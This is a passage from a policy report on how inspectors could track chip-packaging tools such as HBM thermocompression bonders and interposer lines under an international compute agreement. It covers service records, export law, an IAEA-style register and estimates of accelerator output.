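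Memory can run just as fast over coarser wiring. *Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (2020), a paper from the packaging contractor Amkor, argues that silicon limits connections between dies to about 4 gigahertz and that polymer can carry faster signals. Amkor sells organic interposers, but Amazon's accelerators support the argument. Patel, Nishball and Chu report in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (2025) that Trainium3 uses CoWoS-R and runs its HBM3E at 9.6 gigabits a second per connection, the fastest they had seen.

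The Trainium figures in the table are calculated from those connection speeds. The MI250X figure comes from TweakTown's *AMD unveils MI250X MCM GPU diagram* and the B300 figure from Epoch AI.

| Accelerator | How it joins logic and memory | HBM stacks | Total bandwidth | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | Fan-out bridges | 8 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Organic interposers | 4 | 2.9 TB/s | 0.7 TB/s |
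| Amazon Trainium3 | Organic interposers | 4 | 4.9 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | CoWoS-L | 8 | 8 TB/s | 1 TB/s |

Trainium3 gets more bandwidth from each memory stack than Nvidia's B300 does, but its total is lower because it has half as many stacks. The MI250X used an older generation of memory, which explains much of its lower bandwidth.

Amazon accepted some limits. Each Trainium package has two separate organic interposers, and its two compute dies communicate through the package substrate. In Trainium2, this slightly slows each die's access to memory on the other side, according to SemiAnalysis. Marvell, which designed Trainium2, also had trouble designing the interposer and needed help from another design firm, Alchip.

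HBM4 will make coarse wiring harder to use because it doubles the number of connections. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a Marvell design that avoids this by running half as many connections at twice the speed. The design needs a special base die made on an advanced logic process, and a country without such a process might struggle to produce that die.

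A CoWoS-R line uses no silicon interposer wafers, so it doesn't need the deep etching or via plating used to make them. It still needs HBM, bonders to attach the dies, and large substrates. Trainium3's substrate, for example, has 20 layers of ABF film. A count of silicon interposers would leave out Trainium entirely, but inspectors at TSMC's packaging plants would still see it.

### Fan-out packages

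In fan-out packaging, the manufacturer sets dies in moulding compound and builds wiring that extends beyond their edges. AMD's Navi 31 graphics processor uses a version in which the manufacturer places the dies before building the wiring. TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* describes a larger fan-out device, a test package for network switches with ten dies and 2,100 square millimetres of wiring but no HBM.

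In the MI250X and related chips, AMD added small silicon bridges to carry the dense connections between logic and memory, a design it called an elevated fan-out bridge. SemiAccurate's *AMD outs Milan-X, MI200, and bridges* (2021) explains that the bridges and the moulding around them sit on top of an otherwise conventional substrate. Dhavaleswarapu puts silicon wiring at 500 to 1,000 wires per millimetre per layer, compared with 220 to 250 for organic wiring alone.

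AMD did not need TSMC to assemble these packages. Dick James, a chip analyst, suspected in 2021 that a contractor did the work, because the Taiwanese firm SPIL had announced a similar process the year before. TechInsights' *Disruptive Event* later identified SPIL's technology in the MI210, a smaller member of the same family.

AMD's next accelerator, the MI300, went back to a silicon interposer, according to *Trends and Infrastructure for AI* (Vardaman, 2025). But in June 2026, *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck* (Borecraft, 2026) reported that AMD was expanding its use of bridges through two Taiwanese contractors, ASE and Powertech, because CoWoS was in short supply.

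Fan-out bridges remove the large interposer but still need HBM, die attachment and an ABF substrate. They mainly change where inspectors have to look. Monitors at every TSMC packaging plant could miss an AMD accelerator that a contractor assembled, even if TSMC made the logic dies. Inspectors would have to follow those dies from the foundry to each contractor.

### Intel's embedded bridges

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) puts silicon bridges inside the substrate. The substrate maker leaves cavities for them and builds wiring over the top. Only neighbouring dies get the dense connections, and all other connections use the substrate's coarser wiring. Intel's Ponte Vecchio accelerator combined EMIB with HBM and stacked logic dies.

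A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vias to the bridges so that power can flow straight up through them. Intel claims that this reduces the voltage drop by 68–80%. Intel's simulations show EMIB-T carrying HBM4E signals at 12 to 16 gigabits a second, but they don't show what share of packages would work in production. Ahmad and colleagues consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, though behind it in several respects.

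Google may be the first large customer. SemiAnalysis says Google will use EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU, according to Tom's Hardware (*Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction as chip designers look to skirt TSMC's CoWoS constraints*). The reported order is for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028*).

Lower yield could be the main drawback of switching. Lin cites the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who put EMIB-T's yield in validation at 90%, compared with TSMC's target of about 98% for its 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages. To finish 3 million packages, Intel would have to start about 3.3 million at 90% yield, roughly 270,000 more than at 98%. Each failed package could also waste good logic dies and HBM. The yield in volume production could be quite different from the yield in validation.

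EMIB-T still needs deep etchers to make its vias, but very few of them. One of Intel's test bridges measures 3 by 18 millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 1,300 before edge losses and defects. If each package had ten bridges, 3 million packages a year would need about 23,000 wafers. One etcher processing ten wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year could handle three times as many. Counting etchers therefore doesn't give a useful upper bound on EMIB-T production.

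The substrate becomes more useful as evidence, because only some substrate makers can embed bridges accurately. Inspectors could ask those firms how many substrates with cavities they had made for each accelerator. Inspectors would also need access to packaging plants outside Taiwan. Lin cites a report that Intel has set up the process at Amkor's Songdo plant in South Korea.

### Packaging on panels

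Panel-level lines, like the one TSMC plans to test, use large rectangular sheets instead of round wafers. Manufacturers already make ordinary substrates, including those for EMIB, on panels. Ahmad and colleagues saw a severely warped Intel test package that was 240 millimetres square, a quarter of a panel.

Panels waste less space than round wafers. Four of Intel's squares cover 480 by 480 millimetres, enough for 16 square packages of 14 reticles each. A 300-millimetre wafer holds only three such packages, so the panel would produce more than five times as many from 3.3 times the area.

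Panels could also use different materials. *Ultra High Density RDL on Glass Core Substrate for Heterogenous Integration* describes fine wiring on glass, which loses less signal than silicon and comes in large sheets.

A panel line would need equipment that can coat, plate and align patterns across a sheet much larger than a wafer, and some of that equipment might come from makers of displays or circuit boards. It would not need bonders, grinders or lithography machines built for 300-millimetre wafers, so a register limited to wafer equipment would miss it. The line would still have to place logic dies and, for most accelerators, HBM stacks.

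### The steps that most processes share

The table lists the main items an agreement might track and the processes that could make each unnecessary.

| Item or step | How a manufacturer could avoid it |
|---|---|
| TC bonders for memory | Ordinary flip-chip bonders with reflow, perhaps at lower yield; wafer-to-wafer bonding |
| Temporary bonders for memory | Often wafer-to-wafer bonding |
| Silicon interposers | Organic interposers, fan-out bridges or EMIB |
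| Vias in stacked memory | Vertical wires or unstacked memory, probably with much lower bandwidth |
| Thinning memory dies | Unstacked memory; stacks with wires also normally use thinned dies |
| ABF substrates | None of the joining processes above avoids them |

Vias in stacked memory are the best of these to track. Both reflow stacking and wafer-to-wafer bonding need them, and so does every way of joining HBM to logic. A manufacturer that gave them up would probably have to accept much lower bandwidth, as Huawei appears to have done with the 950PR. Thinning and ABF film are just as widespread, but so many other chips need them that tracking them would reveal less.

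Inspectors should track the packaging step as well as the machines. At a DRAM plant, they could count the wafers that receive vias and follow them to whichever plant stacks them. That count would stay useful even if the plant bought Chinese etchers, replaced TC bonders with flip-chip machines, or sent its HBM to an EMIB line instead of a CoWoS line. It would not cover memory from an undeclared plant, so inspectors would still need equipment records for that.

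The register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose gives CoWoS as an example of a packaging process. An agreement's annex should define equipment by what it does, such as making vias in memory wafers, stacking memory dies or joining memory to logic. Otherwise a company could argue that a fan-out or EMIB line was exempt. Defining equipment this way would cover some general-purpose machines, so the agreement might require owners to report a flip-chip bonder only when they use it for one of those steps.

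Counting memory would not cover the 950PR, because similar memory goes into phones and other ordinary devices. For accelerators like that, inspectors would have to follow the logic dies from the foundry to the packaging plant.

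## Toolmakers' service work and the governments that regulate them

In April 2025, Hanmi Semiconductor recalled about 60 engineers from SK Hynix, which had ordered thermocompression (TC) bonders from Hanmi's rival Hanwha Semitech the month before. A toolmaker with that many engineers in a customer's plant can learn much more about its machines than its sales records show. The dispute also gives some idea of how a memory maker copes when a toolmaker withdraws its engineers.

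### What happened when Hanmi withdrew its engineers

In September 2024 Hanmi set up a service team of more than 40 people solely for SK Hynix, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Establishes Dedicated A/S Team for SK Hynix*. If SK Hynix owned nearly 200 Hanmi bonders, as its purchases suggest, the 60 engineers would be about one for every three machines. Some of them probably looked after other machines, since Hanmi supplied SK Hynix with more than ten types of equipment.

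SK Hynix ordered 12 bonders from Hanwha for 42 billion won. Besides charging for maintenance, Hanmi raised its prices from 1 April, according to Chen and Hsiao's *Hanmi Semiconductor hikes key HBM equipment price, likely impacts SK Hynix*. It was Hanmi's first increase since it began supplying the machines in 2017. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers* calls the withdrawal of the engineers unprecedented in the equipment industry.

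Nobody reported that SK Hynix lost output. On 24 April the company said it planned to ship a little over 10% more DRAM in the second quarter than in the first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Variables Impacting Continued HBM Sales Growth*. It also wanted twelve-die stacks to make up more than half of its HBM3E shipments. These were plans, and SK Hynix had good reason to keep quiet about trouble with a supplier. But promising more twelve-die memory would have been reckless if its managers expected the bonders to stop within weeks.

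Hanmi's engineers returned to SK Hynix in May, after SK Hynix placed an order worth $30.7 million (about 43 billion won), as Tsai and Wang report in *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order*. It made up more than three quarters of the value of SK Hynix's orders from Hanmi in all of 2025. SK Hynix may have placed the order partly to get the engineers back, although it was expanding and needed bonders anyway. It had also begun looking for alternatives to all of Hanmi's equipment, according to TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025).

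SK Hynix could apparently manage without Hanmi's engineers for about a month, but it wanted them back. The episode doesn't show how the bonders would have performed after a year. SK Hynix had years of experience with the machines, and its own staff presumably did much of the routine work, so a less experienced manufacturer might have struggled sooner.

The commercial dispute between Hanmi and SK Hynix would have stopped Hanmi's service reports from SK Hynix's plant for weeks, even though nobody had broken an agreement. Inspectors who relied on those reports would need the right to send other engineers during such disputes.

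### What a service visit reveals

Hanwha opened a service centre beside SK Hynix's Icheon site in May 2025. Its staff install and inspect bonders, help run the process, deal with breakdowns and pass on the customer's requests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix*. Hanmi now has offices at SK Hynix's HBM plants in both Icheon and Cheongju, as 이 reports in *한미반도체, SK하이닉스서 감사패…HBM 10년 동맹 인정*. Engineers working this closely with a customer could record several things an inspector would want to know.

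| Service record | What it could show | How an owner could mislead an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Whether the machine is still at its registered address | Move it between visits |
| Hours run or dies placed | How heavily the owner uses it | Reset the counter or replace the control computer |
| Parts used | Whether wear matches the declared use | Buy copies or take parts from another machine |
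| Software version | Whether anyone has upgraded the machine or changed what it can do | Reinstall the old version before a visit |

The counter is probably the most useful of these. If a bonder's counter read 4 million dies in January and 4.9 million in July, the bonder placed 900,000 in six months, about half of what it could place at the speed assumed earlier. A sales ledger wouldn't show whether the machine was running at half speed, at full speed, or sitting in a crate.

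An owner who reset the counter would still have to explain the wear on the machine. If the counter showed 900,000 placements but the plant had bought enough bonding tips for 3 million, the engineer would have reason to ask why. A software version that the toolmaker never installed on that machine would also suggest that someone else had worked on it.

Hanmi's decision to charge for maintenance could mean it sees less of its machines, because customers may train their own staff and call Hanmi less often to avoid the fees. The parties to an agreement could pay for one visit a year to each bonder, which would cost little compared with the machine's $2 million price.

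### Running and reselling machines without the maker

ASML has a stronger hold over the owners of its EUV machines than Hanmi has over the owners of its TC bonders. An EUV light source fires a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, and the tin gradually dulls the mirror that collects the light. Owners need replacement parts that only ASML and its suppliers can make. The parts that wear out in a TC bonder, such as heaters and vacuum tips, are much simpler, and a good machine shop could probably copy many of them.

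Calibration would be harder. If the cameras and bonding heads drifted out of alignment, yields would fall long before the machine stopped. A commercial memory maker would call the supplier, but a government building accelerators in secret might accept the losses and keep running the machine, perhaps for years. Hybrid bonders can tolerate less drift because they have to place dies much more accurately.

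Withholding service is therefore a poor way to shut down TC bonders. Service visits can still help inspectors find the machines, as long as the owner thinks the visits are worth having. Owners need the most help when they first start using the machines. A Hanwha representative said the company's engineers had to check the machines frequently because SK Hynix had only just begun using them.

Resale is a bigger problem for bonders than for EUV machines. Moving an EUV machine means taking it apart and rebuilding it, which would be very difficult without ASML. A bonder fits on a truck, and its second owner could hire an independent technician. A dealer refurbishing it might replace the control computer, which would erase the service history. The register should therefore include both the frame's serial number and those of major parts, such as the bonding heads and the stage.

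### Where the suppliers build their machines

Hanmi makes its TC bonders at six factories on one site in Incheon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge*. An inspector could therefore check most new HBM bonders in one place. Hanmi's hybrid bonders will come from another factory in the city, now due to open in the first half of 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 2세대 하이브리드 본더 연내 출시* (2026). Other suppliers spread production across several countries. The table gives the main export law of each company's home country.

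| Supplier | Headquarters | Manufacturing sites | Home country's export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi | Incheon, South Korea | Incheon | Foreign Trade Act |
| Hanwha Semitech | Seongnam, South Korea | South Korea | Foreign Trade Act |
| SEMES | Cheonan, South Korea | South Korea | Foreign Trade Act |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Singapore, Malaysia and China, among others | Strategic Goods (Control) Act |
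| Besi | Duiven, Netherlands | Several countries, including Malaysia | EU dual-use regulation and Dutch rules on chipmaking tools |
| EV Group | St. Florian am Inn, Austria | Austria | EU dual-use regulation and Austrian law |
| SUSS | Garching, Germany | Germany and Taiwan | EU dual-use regulation and German law |
| Tokyo Electron | Tokyo, Japan | Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
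| Disco | Tokyo, Japan | Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| Applied Materials | Santa Clara, United States | United States and Singapore, among others | Export Control Reform Act |
| Lam Research | Fremont, United States | United States and Malaysia, among others | Export Control Reform Act |

Export controls normally apply where the goods leave from, so the law of the toolmaker's home country may not cover a particular machine. If Besi shipped one bonder from the Netherlands and an identical one from Malaysia, two governments would hold the export records. An agreement could avoid gaps by requiring the parent company to report every machine, wherever its subsidiaries build it.

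Service staff may also come under a different government's rules. Hanmi plans to set up an American subsidiary for sales and customer support by the end of 2026, according to Edaily. American restrictions on helping Chinese chipmakers would then apply directly to its staff.

Techzine's *American chip companies want to acquire Dutch BESI* reports that Applied Materials and Lam both showed interest in buying Besi, the leading maker of hybrid bonders, and that a takeover would need a national security review. Besi wants to stay independent. In October 2026, Applied said it did not plan to go beyond its proposed stake of about 20%, CNA reported. A full takeover would give Washington more influence over Besi's records.

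*IDG leads race for ASMPT's SMT unit valued at over US$1 billion* (The Standard, 2026) reports that ASMPT is listed in Hong Kong and that the Dutch toolmaker ASM International owns 25% of it. In May, Applied Materials agreed to buy ASMPT's NEXX business in Massachusetts, which makes plating equipment for panels (Applied Materials, 2026). ASMPT also considered selling its circuit-board assembly unit but decided in November to keep it, according to *ASMPT retains SMT solutions segment amid growing AI infrastructure demand* (Zhong, 2026). When a toolmaker sells a business, the buyer should have to take over that business's past sales and service records.

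### What governments can require

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, compared several governments' powers in its 2025 paper *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. It found that American allies can generally put chipmaking tools on their own control lists, but have much weaker powers over particular customers, servicing and machines already exported.

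| Government | Restrict named buyers | Restrict servicing | Control foreign-made goods or re-exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through the Entity List | Yes, including help for advanced chip production in China | Yes, if the goods depend on American technology |
| Netherlands, Germany, Austria | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction | No equivalent to the American rule |
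| Japan | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction | No equivalent |
| South Korea | Yes, but with narrower powers than the United States | Only for weapons of mass destruction, though a technology protection law can block some transfers | No equivalent |

CSIS did not survey Singapore, although Singaporean companies supply about half of the bonders on SK Hynix's HBM4 lines. Singapore's export law covers goods passing through the country and deals that its firms arrange abroad, but it may not let the government require ASMPT to report on a routine repair in South Korea.

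Companies can get around a simple list by moving production abroad. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries instead, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal because Japan had no power over goods made abroad. A bonder maker could do the same if only its home plant had to report.

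Governments can still use export control lists to regulate some service work. A government that can't regulate a repair can often control the spare part or software that the engineer brings, and it can make reporting a condition of the export licence. This would cover only new exports, so most governments would probably need new laws to get reports on machines sold years ago or on visits in which the engineer replaced nothing.

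Existing international bodies would be too slow for this. Adding an item to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on sensitive technology, can take up to three years, and every member, including Russia, has to agree. Even when Japan and the Netherlands acted outside Wassenaar in 2023, Chinese firms had months to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A register that included past sales would be less vulnerable to a rush of purchases before it took effect.

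China may have fewer legal obstacles than U.S. allies. According to CSIS, China's recent laws apply beyond its borders and let it restrict particular users and uses. If Beijing joined an agreement, it could probably order Chinese toolmakers to report, but it might not enforce the order.

### A possible reporting scheme

An agreement could begin with a register of every HBM bonder, hybrid bonder and via etcher, including machines sold before it took effect. Each entry would list the maker, model, serial numbers, address, owner and whoever controls the owner, as well as the number of bonding heads for TC bonders. Toolmakers would supply sales records and owners would declare their machines, so that inspectors could compare the two.

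Toolmakers would give notice before each shipment and confirm installation within 30 days, much as the American exception for some listed factories already requires. Owners would have to report before moving, selling, converting or scrapping a machine. After every service visit, the engineer would file a short log listing the location, counter reading, major parts replaced and software version. If a machine went a year without a log, inspectors would ask to see the machine.

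Spot checks would test whether the logs were accurate. Suppose a country has 1,000 registered bonders and ten are missing from their declared addresses. Inspectors who checked 100 bonders at random would have about a 65% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. Checking 200 would raise the chance to about 89%. Spot checks would make it risky to move registered bonders to a hidden plant, but they would not find unregistered ones.

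For general-purpose equipment such as grinders, this would require too much paperwork for the information it would provide. Owners might instead report those machines only at plants that make HBM or package accelerators.

### How nuclear export reporting compares

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar but simpler system since the late 1990s under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a country can add to its inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments drew up the model text in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and more than 140 countries now have a protocol in force.

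The protocol requires governments to report exports of specified equipment and materials, such as centrifuge parts and reactor-grade graphite, within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The IAEA can then ask the importing government to confirm what arrived.

| | Additional Protocol | Possible register for packaging tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports an export | The exporting government | The toolmaker, with a copy to its government |
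| What the report contains | Item, quantity, intended location and date | The same, plus serial numbers and the owner |
| What happens after delivery | The importing government confirms the details if asked | Owners report moves, and engineers file service logs |
| Domestic production | Governments declare the scale of certain manufacturing each year | Toolmakers declare every machine |
| Visits | Usually at 24 hours' notice, for specified purposes | Random checks and visits to machines without recent logs |

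A country that makes its own centrifuge rotors has to tell the IAEA about that work even if it exports nothing. This is a useful precedent for China, because the same principle would cover a Chinese company that built bonders only for Chinese customers.

A packaging register would share two gaps in the nuclear system. The nuclear list mainly covers items designed or prepared for nuclear use, so it leaves out many ordinary machine tools that could also make centrifuge parts. HBM bonders would fit such a list fairly well, but grinders and flip-chip bonders would not. Governments also can't report trade they don't know about. In 2003, officials intercepted centrifuge parts that a Malaysian factory had made for Libya's secret programme. Malaysia had no Additional Protocol at the time, and the traffickers had disguised what the parts were for.

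A government can also stop cooperating. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring of centrifuge production that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA later said it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not reconstruct a complete record. A two-year break in reporting on bonders could leave a similar gap, because returning inspectors would not know what Chinese toolmakers had built in the meantime.

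An unexplained bonder would be harder to interpret than an unexplained centrifuge. A centrifuge for enriching uranium has few other uses, so an unexplained one is alarming, but an unexplained bonder might belong to a company that forgot to report a move. Inspectors would have to deal with many such innocent mistakes without getting used to ignoring unexplained machines.

### Objections from suppliers and their customers

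Toolmakers would worry first about trade secrets, because an order reveals when a customer plans to expand and a service log could reveal the customer's yields. Customers have become more guarded about this information. The South Korean business magazine Hankyung reported in 2026 that Hanmi could no longer voluntarily disclose orders because its customers had asked for secrecy.

Companies must still disclose large contracts, but smaller contracts can go unnoticed. In September, ETNews reported that Hanmi had begun supplying interposer bonders to a Taiwanese foundry, the first South Korean machines of this kind to qualify for mass production there. Hanmi did not disclose the customer or the value, and the order was thought to be just below the disclosure threshold. For most companies on South Korea's main market, the threshold is 5% of the previous year's revenue. For Hanmi, that is about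 29 billion won, enough to buy nine bonders at the usual price.

Public filings therefore cannot replace confidential reports to inspectors. The reports could leave out prices, process settings and the customer's product plans. The Additional Protocol lets a country restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there. Such limits would not remove the risk of leaks, and inspectors who had worked for toolmakers might later want to return to the industry. Still, Hanmi's engineers already work inside a plant whose owner also buys from Hanmi's competitors, so the industry has some experience of keeping such secrets.

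Lost sales are a more serious concern. SK Hynix reacted to Hanmi's behaviour by looking for other suppliers, and customers might do the same if only some toolmakers had to report on them. If South Korea joined a register and Singapore did not, ASMPT could offer a similar bonder without the paperwork. All the foreign suppliers would therefore have to start reporting at the same time.

That would leave Chinese suppliers. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) cites a Chinese report that names PrecisioNext as the only Chinese company with a potential alternative to Hanmi's HBM bonders. In May 2025 its Loong machines were unproven in mass production and supported only a few processes, such as bonding through a film. Some Chinese memory makers might respond to a reporting duty by helping PrecisioNext improve the machines.

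But a duty to report would burden a buyer much less than losing access to foreign machines. The same report estimated that a halt in Hanmi's shipments could raise Chinese memory makers' wafer costs by nearly 30%. Hanmi was still seeking business in China in March 2026, when it exhibited interposer bonders in Shanghai. An ordinary memory maker would probably accept some paperwork to get a proven bonder and the engineers who know how to run it, especially if the agreement relaxed export controls in return.

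A government planning to cheat might prefer a worse machine from PrecisioNext because no foreign engineer would ever visit it. Inspectors could not treat such a purchase as proof of cheating, since Beijing already pushes fabs to buy Chinese equipment. They would need PrecisioNext's delivery records as well as Hanmi's, and would have to check PrecisioNext's records against the parts entering its factory and the machines leaving it.

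## From a count of tools to an estimate of accelerators

Once inspectors have a list of thermocompression (TC) bonders, they still have to work out how many accelerators those machines could supply with memory:

accelerators per year = bonders × bonds per hour × hours per year × utilisation × stack yield ÷ (dies per stack × stacks per accelerator)

A "bond" here means placing one memory die, which joins thousands of solder bumps at once. Utilisation is the share of the year that a machine spends bonding, and stack yield is the share of finished stacks that work. The values below are assumptions.

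| Input | Central value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders | 100 | Known from the register |
| Bonds per hour | 500 | 300–1,000 |
| Hours per year | 8,760 | Fixed |
| Utilisation | 70% | 50–85% |
| Stack yield | 70% | 50–90% |
| Dies per stack | 12 | 8–16 |
| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | 4–8 |

With the central values, 100 bonders place about 307 million dies a year, of which about 215 million end up in working stacks. At 96 dies per accelerator, that is enough for about 2.2 million accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026.

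The result is the number of memory sets, which is higher than the number of working accelerators because some packages fail when the manufacturer joins the memory to the logic dies. If 80% of packages worked, the 2.2 million sets would yield about 1.8 million accelerators.

### How fast a bonder works

Public figures for the speed of current HBM bonders are scarce. The most detailed source is *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), from the bonder maker Kulicke and Soffa. It gives more than 1,100 dies an hour for bonding through a film and more than 900 for a process that dips each die in flux, apparently on machines with two bonding heads. In one flux process each die took 6.9 seconds, which works out to about 520 an hour for one head and just over 1,000 for two.

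Heating and cooling the head took 71% of the cycle in the film process. The film becomes sticky when warm, so the head had to cool to about 80°C before it could pick up the next die. Kulicke and Soffa then found a way to hand over the die at 150°C, and the machine's speed rose from 1,236 dies an hour to 1,726. A register would list the same machine before and after this 40% increase in speed.

The presentation also lists a "sprint" speed of 3,000 dies an hour for a two-headed machine, but this speed apparently excludes most of the heating and cooling time. An inspector who took that number from a brochure would overestimate output about threefold. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD TCB* similarly advertises handling times of under two seconds. If handling took 29% of the cycle, as in Kulicke and Soffa's example, the full cycle would be about seven seconds, or roughly 520 dies an hour for each head.

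In January 2022, SemiAnalysis estimated that an advanced TC bonder processes 500 to 1,000 dies an hour, and noted that speed varies widely with the accuracy the customer wants. HBM dies have since become thinner and have more bumps, so current machines may be slower. The central value is therefore 500, the bottom of that range, and the low value of 300 allows for difficult products.

The manufacturers disagree about which process is faster. *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, an ASMPT white paper by Eitan, lists low throughput as a disadvantage of bonding through film. But Kulicke and Soffa's film process was slightly faster than its flux-dipping process. Both companies were promoting their own methods, so an inspector would do better to time the machines in the plant.

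World HBM production provides a rough check on the central values. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and to use 52% of the world's HBM. If each accelerator had 96 memory dies, the industry would need about 1.1 billion dies in working stacks. Stacking them would take about 500 bonders at the central speed, utilisation and yield. The industry buys about 200 bonders a year and still uses many older ones, so 500 is believable. But the leading memory makers probably lose fewer stacks than the formula assumes, and nobody has published how many bonders are in use worldwide.

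### How far off an estimate could be

Speed and utilisation alone make the estimate very uncertain. At 300 bonds an hour and 50% utilisation, 100 bonders could supply about 960,000 accelerators. At 1,000 bonds an hour and 85% utilisation, they could supply 5.4 million, nearly six times as many. If the yield also varies from 50% to 90%, the range widens to between 680,000 and 7 million, about a tenfold difference.

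All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they varied independently, and each range were equally likely to contain the true value, the combined range would be

exp √[(ln 3.3)² + (ln 1.7)² + (ln 1.8)²] ≈ 4.2

or about fourfold. The inputs aren't fully independent, though. A manufacturer can run its bonders faster and accept more failed stacks, for example. An inspector looking for a treaty violation should also care more about the top of the range, because a government that wanted more accelerators could run its bonders harder than a commercial company would. For that purpose, the safer estimate is 7 million.

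The estimate depends as much on the accelerator being made as on the bonder. The version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 has four stacks of eight dies, so it needs 32 dies instead of 96. With the central values, the same 100 bonders could supply 6.7 million of these accelerators. Inspectors can determine how many dies an accelerator uses by taking one apart.

Inspectors would also have to decide which machines to count. DS Investment & Securities, a South Korean broker, wrote in *HBM의 승부사* (2024) that each generation of HBM needs its own bonders. If so, an inspector estimating HBM4 output could leave out machines built for HBM3. But the broker was recommending Hanmi's shares, which benefit if customers must keep buying new bonders, and Patel and colleagues think older bonders remain useful at lower speeds. A cautious upper estimate would therefore count bonders of every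 generation.

Counting machines that don't stack memory would be a larger mistake. ASMPT says more than 500 of its TC bonders are running in mass production, but customers use them for logic chips as well as HBM. Putting all 500 into the formula would give 11 million accelerators a year, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia.

Readings from the bonders' counters would remove two of the unknowns, speed and utilisation. Only the yield would be left to estimate, so the range for a known product would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold. Kulicke and Soffa compares the machines' logs with a model of the process to find out why a bonder is running slowly, and inspectors could use the same comparison to question an owner who reported implausibly few placements.

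### How losses build up in a stack

A stack normally fails if any of its layers fails. If each die has the same chance *p* of being attached correctly, the yield of a stack of *n* dies is *p*ⁿ.

| Dies placed correctly | 8-die stacks that work | 12-die stacks that work | 16-die stacks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
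| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

The central yield of 70% for a twelve-die stack therefore means losing about 3% at each die. Cutting that loss to 1% would raise output from the same bonders by 28%. An inspector who checked a plant's yield only once could miss that growth, because the plant would need no new equipment.

Taller stacks have a lower yield and use more dies per accelerator. With a 3% loss at each die, moving from twelve to sixteen dies per stack would lower the yield from 69% to 61% and use a third more dies per accelerator, so the plant would supply about a third fewer accelerators.

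Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of CXMT's eight-die HBM3 stacks work. If all the losses came from stacking, about 4.4% of stacks would be lost at each die, and at the same rate about 59% of twelve-die stacks would work. The real figure would probably be lower, since Wang and colleagues expect stacking to get harder as CXMT adds layers.

Inspectors should also use the yield for only the dies that reach the bonder. CXMT discards about 65% of its memory dies before stacking, which brings its overall yield down to around 25%. The bonder never handles those dies, so inspectors should use the 70% yield for the dies that are stacked. Using 25% would underestimate what a given number of bonders could make by nearly a factor of three.

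### How many bonders China needs

Wang and colleagues expect 30,000 HBM wafers a month from CXMT by the end of 2026. At 500 dies per wafer, and with the central estimates of bonder speed and utilisation, that volume would require about 60 bonders. If each bonder ran for 7,000 hours a year instead of about 6,100, 52 would be enough.

Sixty machines would be a large order for one company, nearly a third of what the industry buys in a year. Lin describes Micron's reported order of about 50 from Hanmi in early 2025 as major. But Hanmi's newest factory could build 60 in less than three months at its 2024 capacity, which Lin reports as 264 a year.

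At CXMT's current yields, with only 35% of dies good enough to stack, about 21 TC bonders would be enough. CXMT might need even fewer machines if it used ordinary flip-chip bonders and a reflow oven. SemiAnalysis estimates that an advanced flip-chip machine places 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour and costs about $450,000. Thin memory dies need more careful placement, which would slow the machine down, but even at 1,500 dies an hour, seven machines could replace the 21 TC bonders.

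The forecast of 30,000 wafers is uncertain. Conventional memory made up about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025, and the prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit HBM production, since ordinary DRAM is more profitable and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. Wang and colleagues assume that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway. They also think CXMT may skip HBM3 and move to HBM3E, which would probably lower its yields at first.

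The government could also push much harder than they assume. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If CXMT converted half of that to HBM, it would need about 120 bonders at its current yields. That is less than the industry buys in a year, but CXMT would also need many more via tools.

### Three forecasts of Chinese HBM

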